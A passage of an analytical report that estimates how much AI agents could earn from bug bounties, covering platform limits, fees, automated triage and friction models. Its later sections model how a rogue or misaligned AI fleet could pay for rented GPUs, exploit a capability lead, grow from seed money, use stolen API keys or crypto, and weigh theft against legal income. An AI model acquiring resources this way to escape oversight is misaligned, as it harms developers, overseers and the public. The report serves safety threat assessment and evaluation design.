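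Apple may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions, including AI findings that nobody has properly validated. It may permanently remove a researcher after more than two such pauses. AI-assisted findings remain eligible if researchers test them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*.

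Immunefi's policy on AI reports is less clear. Under its guide for new hunters, all automated reports count as spam and can lead to an instant ban. But the guide was written well before mid-2024. Immunefi had paid out about $65 million at the time, and by mid-2024 the total had reached $100 million. Its rules page has a narrower ban on AI-generated reports that don't explain the flaw's impact.

### Deposits and fees

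Some cryptocurrency programs require hunters to put down a deposit with each report. On the security platform Cantina, a program can require, for example, $10 or $100. Hunters get the deposit back if the report is valid or an honest mistake, such as a flaw that turns out to be out of scope. They lose it if Cantina judges the report to be low-effort or AI-generated.

If an agent lost a $100 deposit on one report in ten, deposits would cost it an average of $10 per report, or about $79 per accepted report at a 12.7% acceptance rate. An operator with 50 reports awaiting a decision would also have $5,000 held in deposits, which could be a problem for an agent that needs its earnings to pay for servers.

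Firedancer's fee of one SOL per report is harsher because hunters never get it back. Its developer, Jump Crypto, held a security contest in April and May that drew 809 reports from 162 researchers. According to BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt*, only 127 distinct findings remained after review, and at one point 299 reports were waiting. Jump Crypto introduced the fee in October.

One SOL was worth around $73 in late November, according to CryptoPotato's *Solana (SOL) Suffers Its Worst Year So Far* (2026). For an agent with FireCompass's acceptance rate, the fee per accepted report is:

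**$73 ÷ 0.127 ≈ $575**

If FireCompass had paid this fee on all 150 of its reports, its costs for the quarter would have risen from $15,000 to $25,950, and its break-even bounty from $789 to $1,366. An agent with half of its reports accepted would pay only $146 in fees per accepted report.

Jump Crypto doubled its rewards until November 20 to compensate for the fee, so hunters could earn $2,000 to $200,000 for most valid findings. Without the doubling, those rewards range from $1,000 to $100,000. A fee of $575 per accepted report takes more than half of a $1,000 reward but less than 1% of a $100,000 one, so it mainly discourages agents from reporting minor flaws.

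### How platforms notice unusual accounts

Platforms look at an account's history, the number of reports it files and how similar those reports are to others. A new account that files dozens of reports in its first week stands out, especially if most of them fail. Bugcrowd says many of its low-quality reports came from new or rotating accounts, including several controlled by the same person. It also noticed people using its verdicts as feedback to train AI systems.

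Lee says HackerOne prioritises reports using past results, which also help it distinguish an experienced researcher from a new account that relies entirely on automated tools. The company has separate agents for finding duplicates and for identifying urgent reports.

None of these signs proves that an AI agent wrote the reports. A talented newcomer may file many reports in a week, and two people using the same scanner may write nearly identical ones. Platforms that act on the quality of reports don't have to decide who or what wrote them, which may be why so many of the 2026 limits depend on accuracy.

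### Automated closure

AI agents process close to half of HackerOne's reports and can close clear-cut cases without an analyst if they are spam, duplicates, or reports classed as informative or not applicable. Lee says HackerOne introduced automatic closure gradually, after the agents had shown higher accuracy than its existing baseline. If the researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it. Programs can reopen any closed report.

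HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, has gone further. Ng reports that the platform's AI was handling 70% of submissions without human help by October and that the company wanted to reach 85% by the end of the year.

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes such a system in more detail. Elastic, a search and security software company, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. Its AI agent first summarises the researcher's claim, then checks whether the behaviour is a flaw or an intended feature. It also assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has the same access by other means. A second agent assesses the report independently before reading the first agent's analysis.

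If the report looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. The process typically costs about $2, while a senior engineer would spend 30 to 60 minutes on a report. A human at Elastic still makes the final decision, and the company says it isn't comfortable letting AI close reports by itself.

Cheaper checking could partly offset the fall in rewards. Under the earlier formula for the highest worthwhile bounty, a company that accepts a quarter of its reports could pay $320 more per accepted report if checking a report cost $20 instead of $100.

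#### What companies publish about accuracy

Lee says HackerOne's agents match or beat its human analysts on the simpler verdicts, but gives no error rate. Bug hunters would most want to know how many reports of real flaws the agents close by mistake.

Elastic says its AI system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. On a smaller sample, five rounds of adjustments raised accuracy from 75% to 84%. They also raised precision, the share of the reports favoured by the AI that human analysts had also accepted, from 52% to 68%.

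Agreement rates can be misleading when most reports are bad. If humans accept 12.7% of reports, a program that rejects everything will match their decisions 87% of the time. Elastic's precision figures show that its system does better than rejecting everything, but they don't show how often it would have rejected reports that humans accepted. In early testing it was too strict on reports of cross-site scripting, a common website flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

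Even a few wrongly closed reports would matter to an agent with a thin margin. If HackerOne had wrongly closed one in twenty of the reports that earned FireCompass its estimated $20,700, the quarter's profit would have fallen from $5,700 to about $4,700.

### Privacy, exclusion and wrongful rejection

The limits also affect honest people. To pass HackerOne's identity checks, researchers must give a passport or similar document to Veriff, an outside verification company. HackerOne encourages researchers who want to stay anonymous to report under a pseudonym, and they can still use one publicly after being verified. The companies they report to can't see their verification status. But HackerOne and Veriff will know who they are, which may discourage someone whose employer or government disapproves of security research.

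Others can't complete the identity check. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose documents Veriff doesn't support, and those under 18 have to ask for an alternative. Oyama and colleagues point out that deposits are also harder for researchers without ordinary bank accounts. Most of these people can therefore submit only to unpaid disclosure programs.

Demands for proof can also lead reviewers to wrongly reject reports. Oyama and colleagues describe how this happened to GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys. It reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports as "informative" because it hadn't shown that the keys could be exploited. GitGuardian said that proving this would have required an actual attack.

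If such experiences drive skilled hunters away, as Shah warned in IT Brew, companies may receive fewer of the reports they most need as well as fewer bad ones.

### When friction helps or harms a company

Oyama and colleagues model this trade-off. They combine identity checks, deposits, caps and demands for proof into one cost of taking part, which they call friction. Attackers don't face this cost because they never submit reports.

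A company first sets its bounty for severe flaws, and expert researchers join until the expected payoff for one more would only just cover the friction. They then race a fixed number of attackers to each flaw, as described earlier. The company's cost is:

**breach damage + bounties + triage burden × researchers' total search effort**

The triage burden is the cost of handling the reports that one unit of search effort produces. More friction drives some researchers away, so the company pays less for bounties and triage. But attackers then face less competition and find more flaws first, which increases the damage.

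The main example has ten attackers, and more friction cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who remain each search harder, but researchers' total effort still falls by 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68. The costs below are in the model's units, not dollars.

| Triage burden | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
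| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

With no triage burden, friction adds 1.18 more in damage than it saves in bounties. It also cuts total search effort by 5.57, so it starts to help when the triage burden per unit of search effort exceeds 1.18 ÷ 5.57, or about 0.21. This threshold rises with the cost of a breach. It is 0.12 if a breach costs a third as much, and 0.85 if it costs a little over three times as much.

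These results assume that the company keeps its bounty fixed. If it can adjust the bounty whenever the rules change, friction never helps in the main example, because the company could instead reduce the number of reports by lowering its bounty, which would also save money.

The model leaves out the worthless reports that the rules were meant to stop and includes only those from experts looking for real flaws, so it probably understates the benefit of friction in 2026. It also assumes that attackers gain about three times as much from a flaw as researchers do, so attackers win most of the races. If attackers are less successful, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. If attackers and researchers mostly look for different flaws, losing researchers does less damage than the model predicts.

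A company can test its own rules without knowing its triage burden. The rules have definitely helped if:

**savings on triage and bounties > cost of a breach × fall in valid severe reports**

Suppose new limits save a company $200,000 a year but it receives four fewer valid reports of severe flaws. If a breach would cost $40,000, the company could lose at most $160,000, so the limits have paid off. If a breach would cost $1 million, the possible loss is $4 million, and the test can't show whether the limits paid off, because attackers may never find those four flaws. Oyama and colleagues prefer filters aimed only at bad reports, provided they rarely reject good ones.

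### Fewer rivals for the agents that remain

In the same model, each remaining researcher's chance of being first to find a flaw rises by 36%, from 0.0169 to 0.0230. Limits on submissions could help an accurate AI agent in the same way, by removing its competitors.

In the earlier example of a $100 million pool, each agent costs $60,000 a year and rivals have the equivalent of 1,000 agents. Without limits, the fleet's profit is highest with 291 agents, at $5.1 million. If the operator has only ten verified people, and each account can earn no more than HackerOne's top researcher did, the fleet can gross at most $10.8 million. Earning that much takes 121 agents and leaves a profit of about $3.5 million.

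If the same limits also drove out half the rival agents, the fleet would need only 61 agents to gross $10.8 million. Its profit would be about $7.2 million, more than it could have made without limits.

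## Comparing the ceiling with the cost of dangerous resources

Company searches, lower rewards and submission limits all reduce what agents can earn, and their effects multiply. Combining them takes one simplification. Let *B* be the money that agents still compete for, and *m* the share of it that rivals already spend on searching. For the most profitable fleet, the contest model then gives:

**gross earnings = B × (1 − √m)**

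**net earnings = B × (1 − √m)²**

The earlier estimate of 780 to 1,200 rival agents in a $100 million pool puts *m* between 47% and 72%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | | | |
| Reports per year | 600 | 600 | 302 |
| Paid reports per year | 76 | 76 | 29 |
| Average bounty at current rates | $1,090 | $1,090 | $4,444 |
| Change in rewards | −50% | −20% | None |
| Gross earnings | $41,000 | $66,000 | $128,000 |
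| Running costs | $96,000 | $60,000 | $13,000 |
| **Net earnings** | **−$55,000** | **$6,000** | **$115,000** |
| **A fleet** | | | |
| Total pool | $181M | $224M | $267M |
| Reachable share | 22% | 42% | 73% |
| Reachable pool | $39M | $93M | $195M |
| Share left after companies' own searches | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Change in rewards | −50% | −20% | None |
| Money agents still compete for (*B*) | $4.9M | $49.6M | $195M |
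| Rivals' spending as a share of *B* (*m*) | 72% | 60% | 47% |
| Yearly cost per agent | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Best fleet size | 10 | 144 | 700 |
| Gross earnings | $0.7M | $11.2M | $61.3M |
| Running costs | $0.6M | $8.7M | $42.0M |
| **Net earnings** | **$0.1M** | **$2.5M** | **$19.3M** |
| Verified people needed | 1 | 11 | 57 |

For one agent, the low and middle cases extend FireCompass's quarter to a full year. The low case also adds the highest estimate of review costs, which results in a loss of $55,000. An operator who expected that loss would presumably switch the agent off. The high case scales up Thacker and JD's bounties, sets token costs at a tenth of income and leaves out the value of the pair's own time. The changes in rewards are guesses.

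For the fleet, the share left after companies' own searches comes from the long-run results of the stock-and-inflow model. The number of verified people is calculated by assuming that each account earns as much as HackerOne's top researcher, about $1.08 million a year.

Changing any one input from its middle value to its low or high value gives net earnings of $0.9 million to $5.3 million. It is therefore more sensible to expect a fleet to keep a few million dollars a year than $19 million.

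A much simpler calculation gives a similar result. If agents can reach half of the $89.1 million that HackerOne's programs paid, and one fleet wins a tenth of that half, the fleet earns about $4.5 million a year before costs. HackerOne supplies about 40% of the total pool in the middle case, and 40% of the fleet's $11.2 million is also about $4.5 million, though the match is this close partly by luck.

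Actual hackbot earnings have been closer to the low case. BetaNews reports that autonomous agents submitted over 560 valid reports on HackerOne in 2024–25. At that year's average of $954 per report, they would have earned about $534,000 in total, and XBOW's record suggests that many of those reports earned nothing. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these earnings are a weak guide to 2027.

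The high case also includes some money that AI agents would struggle to earn. Google says that live hacking events in Sunnyvale, Las Vegas and Mexico City paid over $2.5 million in 2025, about 15% of the company's bounties for the year.

### Paying for its own computing

A self-supporting agent must earn at least what it costs to run. That is about $60,000 a year if the agent uses a commercial model and FireCompass's budget is typical. The middle-case agent earns $6,000 more than this, so a single bad quarter could leave it unable to pay to keep running.

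But a developer can close a customer's account, so an AI system operating against its developer's wishes would need to run a model itself. The model could be a copy of its own weights or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The largest models need a machine with several GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, puts the median price of renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, at $3.92 an hour in November. A machine with eight of them would cost:

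**8 × $3.92 × 8,760 hours ≈ $275,000 a year**

Prices vary a lot between providers. At the $1.79 an hour that Sarı lists for the provider Lium, the same machine costs about $125,000 a year, slightly less than the high-case agent's gross earnings. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an H100 price of $2.82 an hour for January, or $198,000 a year for the same machine. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200s cost about $560,000 a year at the median price.

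One machine can run several agents at once, so they can share its cost. Five middle-case agents would together gross about $331,000, enough to pay for the eight H100s at the median price if the machine could run all five at full speed. A small group of agents could therefore support itself on bounties in a reasonably good year, provided that a person with identity documents collected the money.

### Renting more hardware

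An agent that only covers its costs stays the same size. One that earns more is more worrying, because it could pay for more copies of itself and put some of them to work on other things.

Bounties set two different limits on growth. A fleet that keeps its profit can spend it on hardware for any purpose. A fleet that reinvests everything in bug hunting can get larger, but it stops growing when the average agent only covers its own cost. Its yearly spending at that point is:

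**B × (1 − m)**

An H100 costs about $34,000 a year at Sarı's median price, which gives the following numbers if all the money goes on hardware.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s that the yearly profit could rent | 3 | 73 | 561 |
| H100s in the largest fleet that bounties could support | 40 | 578 | 3,010 |

In the middle case, the fleet would use all 578 H100s to look for bugs. If it diverted some to another purpose, its income would no longer cover the rental bill. For a misaligned AI with other goals, the 73 H100s it could rent from profit are therefore a better measure of resource acquisition. That is about nine eight-GPU machines, enough to run many agents but very few for training a frontier model.

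Money alone may not secure the hardware. In early November, Sarı could confirm that GPUs were available for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings, although some of the others may have had stock. SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how hard it is to find a cluster to rent. In such a shortage, a new customer with no business history would probably wait behind established ones.

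A middle-case fleet that spent its whole $8.7 million on computing from Anthropic would be a large customer, but its bill alone wouldn't look unusual. About 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

### Matching a frontier laboratory

Bounties pay far less than the resources of a leading AI company cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use.

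The high-case fleet's profit for a year would cover less than ten hours of Anthropic's computing bill. Even a fleet that won the entire $195 million and had no costs could cover only four days.

A rogue system might need only a small fraction of a laboratory's budget, but even 1% of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use would be about $119 million a year, six times the high-case profit. Computing costs are also rising quickly. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts the company's 2025 computing bill at $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 figure, and Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would average $103 billion a year once delivered.

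The comparison with revenue is similar. OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). HackerOne's entire yearly payout is less than 0.1% of that.

But a system that already has a copy of its own weights doesn't need to pay to retrain them. It could do serious harm with stolen data or a well-chosen cyberattack while spending less than a small company does on cloud services. The comparison with a laboratory shows that bounties can't pay for a competing frontier program, but it is much less useful for judging how dangerous a few dozen machines would be.

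### A model months ahead of its rivals

The fleet estimates assume that the agents are about equally capable. A model several months ahead of the others could find flaws that its rivals can't, and none of those flaws would have been claimed yet.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who ran the test on smart contracts for Anthropic in October 2025, also tested models on contracts that real attackers had robbed. Over the previous year, the best models' simulated takings had doubled about every 1.3 months. At that rate, a three-month lead would multiply takings by five and a six-month lead by about 25. The rate is uncertain because two flaws supplied 92% of the value, and the researchers expect growth to level off.

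Bounty income couldn't rise 25-fold, because companies would run out of money or patience first. The stock-and-inflow example gives a more useful upper limit. It starts with 20 months' worth of undiscovered flaws, which would be worth $155 million at the middle estimate of $93 million a year. If the new model opens up a stock of that size and the fleet finds 20% of what remains each month, then over a lead of *T* months it finds flaws worth:

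**$155 million × (1 − e^(−0.2T))**

That is $70 million in three months or $108 million in six. Earning $108 million at HackerOne's latest average of $966 per report would take about 112,000 accepted reports in six months. HackerOne counted only 92,194 valid reports in a full year. The security leaders it surveyed need an average of 30 hours to validate a critical finding, so at that volume many reports would still be awaiting validation when the lead ended.

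HackerOne's payouts rose by 26% during the surge of early 2026, which suggests how much more companies might pay. The next table increases the reachable pool by the same percentage.

| How companies respond | Gain from a three-month lead | Gain from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| They pay for every flaw the fleet finds | $70M | $108M |
| They raise payouts by 26%, and the fleet wins all the money | $29M | $59M |
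| They raise payouts by 26%, and the fleet wins half | $15M | $29M |

A large lead could plausibly bring a one-time gain of $15 million to $30 million before costs. That is six to twelve times the middle-case fleet's yearly profit, and enough to rent about 430 to 850 H100s for a year. This legal bounty scenario should worry a laboratory most, because the leading model would usually be one it had not yet released.

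The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have given software makers early or free access to their strongest models, so companies may already have fixed many of the flaws that a rogue copy could report. From the first week, the fleet would also need verified people whose records are good enough to avoid submission limits.

The lead is also temporary. When a better model can find flaws that earlier models couldn't, the money goes to whoever runs that model, and an agent still using its old weights becomes one of the slow competitors. In the earlier example with 1,500 rivals, agents only 10% slower than the others couldn't make a profit at any fleet size. A rogue system would then have to live on its savings or find another source of income.

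### Small sums as seed money

A ceiling of a few million dollars a year is less reassuring if an agent needs only a few thousand to get started. Thacker and JD may have earned $53,326 in bounties in five months, enough to rent a machine with eight H100s for a little over two months. An agent could use that machine to start something more profitable than bug hunting.

Within bug hunting, more seed money makes a newcomer grow faster but doesn't raise its maximum size. In the middle case, a newcomer earns $1.67 for every dollar it spends while it is still small. If it reinvests everything and receives each bounty two months after paying for the search, it needs about 23 months to grow from one agent to half its maximum of 331, or about 14 months if it starts with ten agents. In both cases, growth then slows as it approaches the maximum.

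The argument is stronger if the agent moves its money out of the bounty market, because the bounty ceiling no longer applies. To turn $50,000 into the $119 million that would match 1% of Anthropic's research computing for a year, an agent would have to double its money about eleven times. At one doubling every three months, that would take nearly three years. But an agent with a business that grows this fast hardly needs bug bounties. A donation or a small freelance contract could supply the first $50,000 just as well, so restricting bounties would only delay the agent.

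*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online essay, describes a version of this danger. Its scenario begins with an open-source agent that can make a modest profit after computing costs, so people launch huge numbers of copies. The essay estimates a 35% chance that something like this will happen within the next few years.

One reply to the essay argues that independent agents couldn't survive competition from companies, which can run the same kind of worker for less. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. At that margin, model use that costs an outsider $60,000 a year might cost Anthropic about $9,000. If Anthropic filled the bounty market with agents until each one grossed $9,000 a year, the outsider would lose $51,000 a year on every agent.

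But Anthropic has more demand for computing than it can meet. Running its own hackbot would mean giving up the $60,000 a customer would have paid for that computing, so its cheap computing doesn't make bug hunting a good business. Ordinary competition among hackbot operators looks like a stronger barrier to growth than a laboratory undercutting them.

### Combining bounties with other income

An agent that can find security flaws can probably also write software, test websites for clients and do other paid work online. A fair assessment of how many resources it could acquire should therefore add up its income from every source. If a fleet of agents netted $2.5 million a year from each of ten markets, the $25 million total would rent about 730 H100s.

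If hardware is easy to rent, the ceilings for separate markets can be added together, because the fleet can expand in each market until another agent would earn only enough to cover its cost. During a shortage, a machine used in one market is unavailable for the others. Someone who can rent only 50 H100s will use them wherever they earn most, so opening a second line of work adds little.

If all the payments go to one person's account, a problem with that account can also cut off the income from every kind of work at once. Spreading the payments over more people makes an accident less likely to stop the fleet, but each person has to be paid and trusted, and any of them could take the money.

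Even ten such markets would cover only about 0.2% of what Anthropic spends on computing for training, research and internal use, but they would be more than enough for a self-supporting fleet. A low ceiling on bounties is therefore fairly good evidence that this market couldn't make an AI system powerful, but weak evidence that the system couldn't support itself.

#### Stolen computing

Theft can provide far more computing than bug bounties can pay for. In March, attackers stole an access key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits in three weeks (METR, 2026). FireCompass's agent would need more than seven years to gross that much at its estimated rate of $83,000 a year.

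METR was an unusually good target. The model's developer had donated the credits, so there was no growing bill to alert anyone, and METR's staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages. Someone used another stolen key to run up a bill of about $82,000 in two days at a small company in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). A stolen key like these only gives access to one company's models, and only until somebody cancels it.

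#### Stolen cryptocurrency

In the test by Xiao and colleagues, the simulated takings from robbing smart contracts exceeded the computing costs by only 6%, compared with an estimated 38% for FireCompass's quarter of bug hunting. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and the researchers expected the cost of finding each vulnerable contract to fall sharply.

The experiment also shows that thieves compete to find flaws first, much as bounty hunters do. Four days after the agent found one of the two flaws, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

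### Would closing the legal route push an agent towards crime?

If platforms shut out AI agents entirely, an agent that needed money would have one less reason to obey the law. How much this matters depends on how the legal income compares with what it could steal. Suppose an agent could steal *X* or earn *Y* legally, faces a probability *p* that someone catches it and shuts it down, and would lose *W* if that happened. An agent that cares only about money will steal if:

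**X − p × W > Y**

Suppose *W* is $1 million and *Y* is $20,000, roughly what a decent hackbot might keep in a year at current rates. An agent that could steal $600,000 of computing would accept a risk of up to 58% with the legal route open and 60% with it closed. The difference is small because bounties pay so little compared with the theft. If the agent could steal at most $40,000, closing the legal route would double the risk it would accept, from 2% to 4%. Losing the legal route therefore has the largest proportional effect on agents that could steal only modest amounts.

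If bounties dried up, an agent that reliably refuses to commit crimes would lose its income. The calculation applies only to an agent willing to break the law for money, and such an agent might steal even while it could still earn bounties. Grego AI's $250,000 bounty was less than 1% of the $27.7 million an attacker could have taken by exploiting the flaw. Honest hunters accept the smaller sum because they want to stay out of prison or don't want to rob people. A misaligned AI may not share either motive.

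Closing the legal route would also leave more unfixed flaws for a dishonest agent to exploit. According to one reply to *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, legitimate AI-run businesses won't use up the opportunities for scams and ransomware. This is true of most honest work, but bug bounty work is a partial exception because it removes some opportunities for crime.

Keeping bounties open to agents that work under a verified person's name therefore seems better than banning all automated work. A complete ban would mostly remove the operators who follow rules. Allowing verified agents preserves their vulnerability reports and leaves a record of who was paid.

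### What laboratories and evaluators test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve AI companies that have published safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require stronger precautions. It gives autonomous replication as an example of these abilities. Earning money is usually treated as one step in replication.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked backwards from autonomous replication to identify four abilities a model would need. Its 2025 tests included making money and buying computing power, and models failed the task that required an identity check. Bounty platforms have since added the same kind of check, so this result is directly relevant to whether an agent could collect rewards without human help.

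Several frameworks now give replication less weight. OpenAI's framework lists replication as a research category, separate from the tracked categories of biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to Future AGI (2026). The same summary says that Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework covers misuse, machine learning research and resistance to shutdown, with no separate level for earning money. Live in the Future, a less authoritative source, says that Anthropic treated self-replication as grounds for its second-strictest safety tier, then reduced it to a checkpoint in late 2024 and dropped it from that tier's thresholds in February 2026.

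A model inside an AI company already has access to more computing power than any bounty could buy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. These agents would use the company's own hardware, so they wouldn't need to earn anything.

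Still, a test of earnings would be cheap to add. An evaluator could give an agent $5,000, a verified human partner and three months, then see whether the balance grew after paying for computing and the partner's time. The gap between *BountyBench* and the real hackbot records shows that passing a set of cybersecurity tasks doesn't establish whether an agent would make a profit. Repeating the test with each new model before its release would also directly measure how much a capability lead is worth.
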